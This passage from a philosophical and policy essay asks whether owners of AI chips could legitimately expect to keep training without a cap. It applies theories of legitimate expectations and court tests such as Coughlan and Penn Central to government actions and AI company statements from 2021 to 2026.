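Kamminga credits Western countries with creating these resources through science, technology and economic organization. He concludes that they are entitled to relatively high emissions as a starting point, which he calls "resources grandfathering." In his view, China, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have no such entitlement, however much they emit, because they did not create the resources. But he also holds that Western countries owe something to people harmed by their excessive emissions, and that they should help pay for the energy transition and for adaptation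 elsewhere because they can afford to.

Kamminga considers the objection that other cultures contributed too. People in the Middle East used oil long before Western companies drilled for it, and Islamic science influenced Europe. He replies that Western inventors still took the decisive step toward industrial use. He also denies that poor countries settled the matter by paying for Western technology, arguing that the original creativity was worth more than the price of the goods.

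Finding a use for something is different from making it. The people who invented surfing gave everyone else a reason to want waves, but few people would say their descendants should have more of them. The inventors of the steam engine may have deserved money or recognition for it, but they did not create the atmosphere's capacity to absorb its smoke. Even patents, which Kamminga's sources credit with encouraging British invention, expire and leave others free to use the idea. It is hard to see why a much older contribution should give a whole group of countries a lasting claim to a larger share of the atmosphere.

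Many of the inventors of AI are still alive, so Kamminga's argument avoids some of the difficulty about descendants when applied to AI. Researchers and engineers created the chips and methods that made large-scale training possible, and without them nobody would want an allowance. But they did not create the world's capacity to tolerate dangerous training. That capacity is scarce because of the risks their inventions brought.

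If invention did support a claim, the shares would not match chip ownership. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most leading language models, in 2017. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialized memory. South Korea would therefore have a substantial claim, although it has no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips. People around the world also wrote the text that developers use to train models. Oracle, one of the five largest owners of AI compute, bought chips and built places to run them, which is a poor basis for claiming to have invented AI.

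## When is an expectation legitimate?

Someone with no claim from first use or invention may still object when rules change suddenly. A company that has spent billions on equipment, for example, can complain that the government allowed the investment and then changed the rules. This complaint depends on what the company expected and whether others have to take that expectation into account, not on how anyone came to own anything.

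### Predicting and being entitled

People use "expect" in two ways, which Brown separates with an example in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*. A family might expect a storm to hit their town, which is only a prediction. They might also expect the local authority to open its storm shelters, usually meaning both that it will and that it should. For an expectation to be legitimate in Brown's sense, the person must believe that someone will and should act in a certain way, and have good grounds for both beliefs.

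A reliable forecast does not by itself create a duty. In a well-known example, Immanuel Kant takes his daily walk so punctually that the housewives of Königsberg set their clocks by him. If he stays home one day to read Rousseau, they have no right to complain. But if two housemates have long taken turns cooking on Fridays, and one makes dinner and the other never turns up, the cook seems to have a complaint. The philosopher Rutger Lazou discusses both cases in the E-IR chapter on stranded fossil fuels. The housewives had at least as much evidence for their prediction as the cook did, so the reliability of the prediction can't explain the difference.

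People can also be entitled to things they don't expect. An employer still owes wages to a worker who was sure the employer would cheat.

### What people lose when rules change

Expectations matter because people act on them. A couple might buy a house to be near a good school that admits local children, taking on a large mortgage and turning down jobs in other cities. If the school then starts choosing pupils by lottery, they have given up money and opportunities they would have kept had they known. In a chapter for E-IR, Lazou argues that correct expectations are valuable because they let people plan, which helps them achieve their goals, meet their needs and run their own lives.

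Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the law should provide this kind of security. As Brown recounts, Bentham compared a hunter, who can expect to keep a deer only as long as he is strong or cunning enough to defend it, with someone who has bought a deer under a system of law and can count on keeping it. Bentham concluded that the law should honor the expectations it creates, which implies that new rules about ownership should leave existing entitlements alone.

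Disappointed plans can involve two losses. Suppose a company spends €40 million preparing a mine that would have earned it €200 million, and the government bans mining just before the mine opens. The company's false belief that mining would stay legal cost it the €40 million, less whatever it can get for the equipment, plus anything it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Lawyers call this a reliance loss, and they call the missed earnings an expectation loss. The value of planning explains why the reliance loss matters, but not why anyone should owe the company €200 million, because the company wouldn't have earned that even if it had known about the ban in advance.

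People in rich countries have built their lives around cheap energy and travel. *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (Meyer and Sanklecha, 2014) argues that frustrating their expectation of continued high emissions would significantly harm them. But almost every reform harms somebody who planned around the old rules. A new bypass can ruin a roadside café, and most people would feel sorry for the owner without thinking the government had wronged the owner. Theories of legitimate expectations therefore need a test beyond harm to decide which expectations are legitimate.

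### Do the rules have to be just?

Bentham's approach suggests that an expectation is legitimate if the law entitles the person to what they expect. Brown objects that customs can matter too. If landowners have long let people live on derelict land, and those people have built homes and raised families there, it seems wrong to dismiss their expectation of staying just because the deeds name someone else.

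The legal test also counts too many expectations as legitimate. A slaveholder in the American South in 1850 had legal title, good reason to think he would keep it, and a lot of money invested. Few people now believe that abolition wronged him.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) ties legitimate expectations to just rules. He compares the distribution of income in a just society to the result of a fair game. If the rules were fair and the players followed them, the result is fair, and there is no separate standard of who should have won. Similarly, if a just society's rules offer high pay to bridge engineers, someone who trains for years and does the job is entitled to that pay and may legitimately expect it.

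Under Rawls's demanding conditions for just rules, everyone must have the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. Economic inequalities must be attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Even a society that met these conditions would not guarantee that high earners stayed high earners. Persad (2017), in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice*, argues that such a society would rightly give no special protection to people who move down the income scale, and that Rawls's idea of legitimate expectations cannot justify such protection.

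Buchanan (1975), in *Distributive Justice and Legitimate Expectations*, took Rawls to mean that expectations are legitimate only if the institutions behind them are just, and he found a difficulty in tying the two so closely. Suppose economists discover in March that paying engineers less would do more for the poorest. Institutions that were just in February have become unjust, and the engineers' expectations lose their legitimacy on the same day, after years of training. Careers would be hard to plan under such a standard.

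Brown replies that Rawls never committed himself to this. Rawls wrote about an ideal society and claimed that just institutions are enough to make expectations legitimate, but he didn't say whether people could have legitimate expectations without them.

The question matters because no actual society meets Rawls's conditions. If full justice were necessary, even a retired cleaner could not legitimately expect her state pension, but if justice were irrelevant, the slaveholder's expectations would count as legitimate. It also matters whether the background institutions or the particular entitlement must be just. The cleaner's pension may be perfectly fair although she lives in an unjust society, while a fairly just democracy might grant one company an indefensible monopoly. If we judged only the background institutions, we could approve the monopoly and reject the pension.

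### Expecting more than a fair share

Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, look for something between these extremes. The expectation they examine, which they consider unjust from the outset, is that people in highly industrialized countries will be able to keep emitting greenhouse gases at their current level. In 2000, those countries emitted 11.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with 2.1 in developing countries and 4 worldwide. Limiting warming to between 2.0 and 2.4°C would mean reducing the world average to between 0.6 and 2 tonnes. With equal shares per person, the industrialized countries would have to cut their emissions by 82 to 95 percent.

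Meyer and Sanklecha first ask whether the expectation is *epistemically* legitimate, meaning that people have good grounds for it as a prediction. If you woke up convinced that the Austrian state was about to give you €50 million, you would have no such grounds, and nobody would have wronged you when the money failed to arrive. The expectation of high emissions, by contrast, accurately reflects present conditions, and the rules that allow those emissions have been in place for a long time. Meyer and Sanklecha assume that states can respond to climate change within their existing legal systems. They concede that the expectation would no longer be well founded if the response required a revolution in how people live and produce things.

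They also concede that they implicitly assume a fair and effective solution to climate change is unlikely any time soon. That forecast may well be right, but it means the emitters' belief is reasonable partly because governments will probably fail to do what justice requires. This is an awkward basis for a claim against those governments.

In their sense, an expectation is *politically* legitimate if the state could not justifiably force people to give it up. They assume that the industrialized countries are legitimate states with legitimate laws. Since those laws allowed high emissions, nobody could justifiably stop people from emitting. This protection lasts only as long as the law does. A motorist who drove at 70 for years on a road with a limit of 70 was entitled to do so, but once the council lowers the limit to 50, the police may fine her for driving at 70. Likewise, a legitimate government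 that passes a legitimate limit on emissions may enforce it against people who expected no limit.

An action can be wrong even if using force against it would be unjustified, so Meyer and Sanklecha also ask whether acting on the expectation is *morally permissible*. They propose four conditions, with the working hypothesis that meeting any one of them is enough.

| Condition | Acting on the expectation is permissible if | Do high emitters meet it? |
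|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | they could not reasonably have known that their emissions were unjustly high | Rarely, after the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Compatibility | it does not conflict with moral principles that people generally accept as relevant | No. People reasonably disagree about the remedy, but not about the need for much lower emissions |
| Possibility | they have no morally better alternative | Often, because one person's cuts will very probably change nothing |
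| Cost | the alternative would cost them far too much for the good it would do | Often, if they would have to abandon their way of life |

The sacrifices they have in mind are large. Someone who planned for a low-emission future while everyone around her carried on as before might study close to home, turn down jobs far away and avoid whole industries.

The possibility condition is open to dispute. The philosopher John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. If he is even roughly right, cutting one's own emissions is a morally better alternative. Either way, neither condition helps a large organization much. A company with a million chips is more like a steelmaker than like the student, and a steelmaker that halves its emissions does measurable good.

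Meyer and Sanklecha add several qualifications. People should make any cuts that leave their way of life intact. For example, if two light bulbs give identical light, people should buy the one that causes lower emissions. They should also think about what their habits are for, since someone who flies across the world to relax may be able to relax nearer home. People may also have a duty to make small cuts if this shows governments that they would accept a fair collective solution, though Meyer and Sanklecha doubt that one person's signal has much effect. They conclude that people may permissibly expect to continue their way of life even though their current emissions are impermissibly high.

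All this concerns people acting without a collective limit. Once a state imposes a legitimate and fair limit, it may force them to comply. If they have an absolute obligation to obey legitimate laws, the four conditions no longer matter. Even if they don't, the law changes the calculation, because breaking it carries penalties and because those who cut back are at less of a disadvantage when most others do too.

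The old expectation still has some force. Meyer and Sanklecha adapt Rawls to argue that institutions need only be just enough, not perfectly just, for expectations formed under them to count. The state should consider the harm of disappointing people, and should introduce the limit with as little disruption as an effective solution allows. This is much weaker than a right to higher emissions, and the expectation would not rule out an abrupt change if an effective solution required one.

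### Who led them to expect it?

On this view, a legitimate government can disappoint people's expectations without wronging them, even if it spent years encouraging those expectations. Brown thinks this leaves out what matters most. He argues that an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if, and only if, the agency was responsible for creating it and already had the authority to make the decision at the time. The person can then reasonably tell the agency that it ought to do what it led them to expect.

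An agency can become responsible for an expectation by creating it intentionally, for example by promising a school the money for a new building. It can also do so negligently, by letting a practice continue without adequate warning when it knows the practice will change, or inadvertently, by acting in the same way for a long time. In the inadvertent case, Brown thinks people can legitimately expect only a fair procedure, such as a chance to object before the change, and not the continued benefit.

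A council's negligence created a legitimate expectation in Trafford, in northern England. A woman received public money to pay for a man's care, and in 2010 she asked the council whether she could use it to employ her son, who lived in the same household. Council policy normally forbade this, but the council gave no clear answer, and she hired him. The council knew this by mid-2012 but waited a year before giving her four weeks' notice that it would stop the payments. The ombudsman found that mother and son had a legitimate expectation because the council had failed to warn them.

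By contrast, a group of Italian investors lost a case against the European Central Bank over Greek government bonds, which they had expected the bank to keep accepting as collateral. In 2015 the EU's General Court found that the bank had made only general statements, and had made clear that it could not control the relevant circumstances. Brown reads the judgment as finding that the bank was not responsible for what the investors believed. A government can likewise avoid responsibility by taking reasonable steps to warn people that a law may change.

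Under Brown's test, an expectation can be legitimate even if the expected treatment is unjust or outside the agency's legal powers. Justice and legality matter later, in deciding whether the agency should fulfill the expectation. The agency's obligation to do so is only prima facie, so a pressing public interest can override it. In a blog post, Brown defends a system in which agencies may frustrate legitimate expectations for the public good if they pay adequate compensation.

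In a chapter for E-IR, Lazou also starts from responsibility but considers Brown's version too generous. Lazou derives the duty from the principle that people should not wrongfully harm one another. Causing a false belief can harm people by ruining their plans, and it is wrongful if whoever caused the belief could have avoided doing so and foreseen the result. Suppose I want a trip to go ahead, so I assure a friend that it won't rain, and a downpour ruins his clothes. I'm responsible for the damage, although nobody promised him good weather. If he had instead inferred good weather from overhearing me hum a cheerful tune, the mistake would be his own. Expectations therefore have to be reasonable given the evidence that people *should* have had, and large companies should have had more of it than small ones.

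On Lazou's account, fossil fuel companies have a stronger claim than states. Governments knew the dangers and still granted exploration licenses and paid subsidies, which encouraged companies to believe that the rules would stay lenient. States that own reserves cannot make the same complaint, because no comparable authority above them could have misled them. But companies can claim only what they spent in reliance on that false belief, not the profits from fuel that justice requires them to leave in the ground.

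Lazou also argues that the longer governments wait to act, the more legitimate it becomes to expect that they never will. This would seem to let an oil company strengthen its own claim by successfully lobbying for delay. Lazou's test of responsibility could avoid this result, since a company that helped create the false impression could hardly hold the government responsible for all of it.

Fergus Green, whose work Lazou discusses, is more skeptical. Green thinks that expectations bind people only when they arise from a shared practice whose rules both sides accept, like the housemates' Friday dinners. Citizens and legislatures have no such practice. A legislature exists to make and change laws, so nobody can reasonably believe that a given law will never change. Lazou answers that someone may still reasonably expect it to last for some time. That seems right, and it suggests that a claim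 should be weaker for investments that would have paid off only in the distant future. *The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition* (2025) similarly argues that the justification for an expectation can weaken over time. It holds that legitimate expectations create pro tanto duties, which changed circumstances may supersede.

### What a promise covers

A promise seems to give people more than an expectation does. If you promise to make me dinner, you owe me dinner, not just my bus fare. So if governments had promised companies that they could extract oil, the companies might claim the oil itself. Lazou examines this possibility too, and thinks it gives the companies little protection.

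One reason is that governments have promised very little about the future. A law that permits drilling today usually doesn't address whether drilling will be legal in twenty years. Licenses typically cover only about five years, while fossil fuel investments take much longer to pay off. Lazou also doesn't accept that governments have made implicit promises of stability. Lazou defends the view that a promise transfers a right to decide. If I promise you dinner, for example, I may no longer go out instead unless you release me. Someone who has never communicated an intention to give up such a right still has it, and governments rarely intend to give up their power to change the law.

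The other reason is that nobody can transfer a right they do not have. If a bank robber promises an accomplice half the loot, the accomplice gains no right to it, because the robber had no right to rob the bank. Lazou concludes that a state can validly promise to let a company extract fossil fuel only within the state's fair share of what the world can still burn. If the state breaks a promise that goes beyond that share, it might have to repay some of the company's wasted investment, but it would not have to let the company drill.

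Others think that an unjust promise still creates an obligation, but that weightier duties override it. On that view, the state should refuse permission but might owe the company the value of what it had promised. Lazou finds this hard to accept, because it would also give the robber's accomplice a claim to compensation for the missing loot.

This reply is convincing about bank robbery, but less so when people reasonably disagree about what justice requires. A government that sold a license in good faith and later accepted a stricter view of its fair share has not behaved much like a robber. If it could cancel the license without paying for the lost benefits whenever its view of justice changed, its promises would be worth little to the people who most need to rely on them.

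### Three legal tests

Courts have had to settle such disputes without first settling on a theory of justice. In English public law, the leading case is *Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had moved Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients to a new facility, promising that it would be their home for life. A few years later, its successor decided to close the facility. The Court of Appeal asked whether breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power, and weighed the unfairness against the public interest. Coughlan won, partly because the promise was explicit, only a few people had received it, and keeping it would cost the authority only money.

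English courts require the assurance to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. They are much more reluctant to intervene over broad national policy. In *Begbie*, decided soon after *Coughlan*, the court refused to hold the government to statements about funding for school places. According to Brown, the court stressed that some of those statements had been mistakes.

International investment law can be more generous to companies. Most investment treaties require states to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", and investors can enforce this before panels of arbitrators. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a Spanish company had bought a hazardous waste landfill, and the authorities refused to renew its permit after local protests. The tribunal ruled for the company, holding that a state must respect the basic expectations that an investor took into account when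 it invested, and should act consistently and with complete transparency. Critics point out that few governments could meet this standard.

Later tribunals have often required more than a stable legal background. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tribunal rejected the tobacco company's challenge to new rules on cigarette packaging. It held that general laws are not by themselves a promise to investors that the rules will stay the same, and that makers of products widely known to be harmful should expect stricter regulation. Foreign owners of coal plants have nevertheless brought claims against governments that are phasing out coal. In *Arbitrating Climate Transition*, Zhu proposes that tribunals interpret such investors' expectations in the context of the climate transition.

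American courts consider an owner's expectations when a regulation reduces the value of property so much that it may amount to a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. In *Penn Central* (1978), New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city because the owner could still earn a reasonable return by using the building as a railroad station with offices and shops, as it had for 65 years. The court treated that use as the owner's primary expectation, so the loss of a profitable new use did not amount to a taking.

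### Can an expectation justify a rule?

Appeals to expectations can easily become circular. If an expectation is legitimate only because a rule is justified, it cannot also justify the rule. For example, emitters argue in a circle if they say that permits should match past emissions because they legitimately expect this, and then say that the expectation is legitimate because it is only fair to allocate permits this way.

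Jeremy Waldron similarly argues in *The Right to Private Property* (1988) that people firmly expect to keep things because others already respect their entitlement to them, so the expectations can't be the source of the entitlement. In a 1992 case about a ban on building near the beach, Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged a tendency toward circularity in relying on owners' reasonable expectations, since these depend partly on what courts allow governments to do.

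Treating expectations purely as predictions does not help determine which ones are legitimate. Companies could reasonably expect compensation for changes in the law if governments always paid it, and none if governments never did. Either practice would look justified once people were used to it, so there must be some other reason for choosing between them.

The argument is not circular if something other than the disputed rule makes the expectation legitimate. Whether an agency gave an assurance, and whether a company spent money relying on it, doesn't depend on which rule would be best for the future. But such facts support only claims in proportion to what was promised or spent. An assurance that a plant may operate until 2035 is a reason to let it operate until 2035, and €40 million of wasted spending is a reason to address that loss. Neither would establish that everyone's share should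 be proportional to what they own.

An old rule can also support a claim about how its replacement is introduced. Students who have spent two years preparing for an examination can fairly object if the board changes the syllabus a week beforehand, and they have a good case for using the old one this year. Their case does not show that the old syllabus is better, or that the board should keep it for students who have not started the course. Meyer and Sanklecha's conclusion avoids the objection in roughly this way, because they use existing expectations to shape the transition to a fair limit, not to decide what the fair limit is.

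Lazou argues that expectations can matter even when people can legitimately expect only what justice already requires, because justice often leaves several options open. For example, a state with a fair amount of oil left to extract may let either of two companies extract it. Once it has promised the oil to one, giving it to the other would be wrong, though it would have been fine before the promise. An expectation can therefore settle a choice between fair options, even if it can't make an unfair one acceptable.

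### Checking a concrete case

The accounts disagree too much to combine into a single test, but they direct attention to much the same facts.

- Did people have good evidence for what they expected, including evidence they should have looked for? Meyer and Sanklecha, Brown and Lazou all ask for good grounds, though Brown leaves more room for unreasonable beliefs. For Rawls, an entitlement under just rules comes first.
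- Did an authority with power over the decision encourage the expectation, or fail to warn that things would change? Brown and Lazou treat this as decisive, and English courts look for a clear assurance. Meyer and Sanklecha do not require one.
- Were the institutions behind the expectation just? Rawls assumes that they were, Meyer and Sanklecha ask only that they be legitimate or just enough, and Brown asks for neither.
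- Is it fair for people to have what they expect? Lazou thinks an unfair promise does not bind, but that people may still recover what they spent because of a false belief.
- What did they spend or give up, and what can they still do with it? This largely fixes the size of a claim for Lazou, and it counted against the owner in *Penn Central*.
- How strong is the case for change? Brown, Meyer and Sanklecha and the English courts all accept that a legitimate expectation can give way to an important enough public purpose.

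## Could chip owners legitimately expect to go on training without a cap?

Chip owners' best evidence is that governments encouraged them. Buying chips and training with them was lawful, no government limited how much compute a company could use for training, and several governments competed to attract the data centers for it. A buyer who expected this to continue was relying on both the law and public policy.

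### What governments encouraged

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, including those used for AI training. He also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, such as loans, grants or tax incentives. Five months earlier, the European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for training very large models. The owner of such a site could fairly say that officials knew it would be used for training.

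Tax law helped too. Since 2025, American businesses have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a profitable company that spends $1 billion on chips pays $210 million less tax that year, but it can't take the smaller deductions it would otherwise have spread over later years. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, exempted their equipment from sales tax until 2035. In 2023, it offered to extend the exemption to 2050 for companies that invested at least $100 billion.

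The best-known subsidy is weaker evidence because it went to companies that make chips, not to those that buy them for training. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress set aside $39 billion for semiconductor factories.

Trump also promised light regulation. In December 2025, he made a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI official policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies went on to make enormous commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's obligations to pay for compute at roughly $800 billion. (An S-1 is the document that a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public.)

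All this shows that governments wanted the data centers, but not that they promised anyone unlimited training. A server that only answers customers' requests gets the same tax deduction as one that trains models, and Trump's permitting order covered inference as well. Virginia's promise gives a company a good claim to tax relief until 2035, but it covered only tax.

### When a limit became foreseeable

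In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no government acted on it. Two months later, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested that countries might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, and that tracking compute could help. After that, OpenAI could not credibly call such a limit unthinkable.

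Governments then began requiring developers to report large training runs. In October 2023, President Joe Biden required them to report runs above 10^26 operations. A million H100s working at half their peak 8-bit rate would reach that threshold in about 28 hours. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks.

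A reporting threshold is ambiguous evidence about whether a cap would follow. Governments can't enforce a limit on training runs they don't know about, so requiring reports could be a first step toward a limit. But it could also mean that officials had looked at large runs and decided that reports were enough. The European Commission announced its gigafactories after the threshold became law, which supports the second reading. Either way, a chip buyer could see that governments thought the size of a training run was related to its danger.

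Trump withdrew one of these warnings when he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A chip buyer that spring therefore had better reason to expect uncapped training in the United States than a buyer a year earlier. California adopted its own 10^26 threshold in September 2025, but like Biden's order, it required disclosure and did not limit training.

Signs that training might be limited became much stronger in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It also suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if Anthropic's peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that this came days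 after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

That month, Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

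David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. His reason was that people who spend trillions on something powerful enough to frighten the public should expect government attention. He said this afterwards, but his reason doesn't depend on hindsight.

The June withdrawal is only indirect evidence that a training cap was foreseeable. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering models it had already released. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes this from a governed pause, which would apply to building the next model and follow a rule that companies had accepted in advance. A company could infer from the withdrawal that the government was willing to act abruptly, but not that it wanted less training.

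In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. According to Lifland and colleagues, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The following week, Lifland and colleagues argued that the government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation.

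On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). By Epoch AI's median estimates, the four men's companies accounted for about 84 percent of the compute that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The four do not speak for Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own many of the chips, but these owners almost certainly knew that their biggest customers were asking for a slowdown.

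### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The political risks include possible nationalization (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also told investors that its stance on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*) and that future orders or laws could limit how it deploys its models (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

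Such warnings are weak evidence of what companies expect. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely tell investors that policy could change, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings that Stanciuc and Zhou describe also concern regulation in general or the use of finished models, not a cap on training specifically.

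Anthropic's warnings deserve more weight than most because Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown six weeks before the filing. A soft drink maker that warns investors about a sugar tax, by contrast, is usually hoping to avoid one.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. On that reading, Anthropic could still object to a cap that applied only to its own training, but it couldn't say that a cap came as a surprise.

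The filing could also give an investor grounds to expect a great deal of training. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The filing describes Anthropic's intentions, so investors could complain to Anthropic if it misled them, but it gives them no complaint against a government that stops the plan. Investors also had notice that profit would not always come first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that this status requires the company to balance shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

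The S-1 can't show what anyone knew before October 2026. Someone who invested in Anthropic in 2022 had not seen these warnings, and the company had not yet asked for a slowdown.

### What the president promised

The White House, meanwhile, rejected limits. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, also defended minimal regulation that weekend (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). On September 14, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). Two weeks later, he and a group of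 company leaders signed an accord under which the industry would police itself, with internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

He went furthest on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as telling other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and "we won't allow that to happen". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because "globalist regulation" would naturally include a worldwide training cap, while "robust regulation" could refer to domestic rules.

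On the first version, the speech is the nearest thing chip owners have to an official assurance that no global cap will bind them. English courts would ask whether it was clear and free of relevant qualifications. In the same speech, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He had told reporters in September that "we can put guardrails", although he doubted the dangers. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that when he then declared a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed, he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. These statements leave him free to intervene whenever he likes, which may reassure a company planning a data center less than a published limit would.

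Trump also cannot decide policy for his successors, and his term ends in January 2029. If a chip bought in December 2026 lasts six years, he will be in office for about a third of its working life. A buyer who thinks a cap is unlikely in any given year still has to consider all six years. If the chance of a cap is 10 percent a year, the chance of six years without one is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent.

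A buyer who expects no cap might turn out to be right. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that even the executive who proposed pacing concedes that the United States and China may not agree on a limit they can verify. But predicting something correctly doesn't give anyone a right to it. The housewives of Königsberg could predict when Kant would take his walks, but he was still free to change his routine. A prediction that governments will fail to agree is a particularly odd basis for complaining if they succeed.

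### A chip bought in 2021 and a chip bought in late 2026

Suppose a cap takes effect in January 2027. One company bought an Nvidia A100, the leading AI chip of its day, in January 2021. Another bought a current chip in December 2026. When the first company made its purchase, no government had a compute threshold, and even the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, published that April, did not contain one. The main tests of legitimacy judge the two purchases as follows:

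| Test | Bought in January 2021 | Bought in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls: an entitlement under just rules | The rules allowed uncapped training but promised nobody that it would continue | The same, and export controls had by then kept some buyers out of the market |
| Meyer and Sanklecha: good grounds, and no legitimate law against it | Yes, until a legitimate cap takes effect | No law against it, but much weaker grounds |
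| Brown: an authority responsible for the expectation | Only through long inaction, which supports a fair procedure at most | Perhaps the American government, though its interventions undercut its reassurances |
| Lazou: a reasonable false belief that someone else caused | Reasonable, but officials did little to cause it | Officials encouraged it, but a large buyer should have known better |
| English courts: a clear assurance | None | None without qualifications |
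| *Penn Central*: an investment-backed expectation | Formed before any public move toward limits | Formed in the middle of a public argument about them |

The earlier buyer does better on most of these tests because it had little reason to foresee a cap. Brown's test is a partial exception. If an expectation is legitimate because an authority encouraged it, failing to foresee a cap can't substitute for that encouragement. In 2021, hardly any official had told companies what to expect about training, whereas by late 2026 the president was talking about it regularly.

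The losses run in the opposite direction. Big cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over about six years in their accounts. At an even rate, the share of the price still to recover is

**1 − age / 6**

This is zero for the A100 and about 99 percent for the new chip. The A100's owner had the better excuse for not expecting a cap, but has already got the value it paid for. The new chip's owner still has nearly all its money at stake, but it bought after the heads of the leading labs had called for a slowdown. On Lazou's view, which limits claims to what people spent because of a reasonable false belief, neither company would get much. An auditor might put the real value of either chip higher or lower, depending on what else its owner can do with it, but not by enough to remove the contrast.

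Many chips fall between these two. For example, nearly four-fifths of the compute available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 was new that year. A company that bought chips in July 2025 did so six months after Trump revoked the American reporting threshold, and in the same month that he ordered faster permits for data centers built for training. In January 2027, it would still have three-quarters of the chips' cost to recover. This is the owners' best case, because the company had real official encouragement and still has much left to recover.

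Even so, the buyer in 2025 knew of the 2023 call for a moratorium and of the European threshold. It could reasonably expect the American government not to cap training without a hearing or time to adjust, but nobody had given it reason to expect that training would remain unlimited for as long as its chips worked.

### Expecting to put other people at risk

An owner can have excellent reasons for an expectation that still shouldn't be honored. Suppose a fireworks factory has operated lawfully for 30 years when inspectors discover that an explosion would destroy the surrounding streets. The owner may deserve time to move, but can't legitimately expect to go on endangering the neighbors because nobody had measured the danger before.

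If states cap training, they will presumably do so because they think it has become dangerous in a similar way. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that AI could make it much easier to build biological weapons or attack hospitals and power grids, and that people might lose control of advanced systems. According to Nolan, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A company whose chief executive believes this will find it hard to argue that its shareholders' plans outweigh everyone else's safety.

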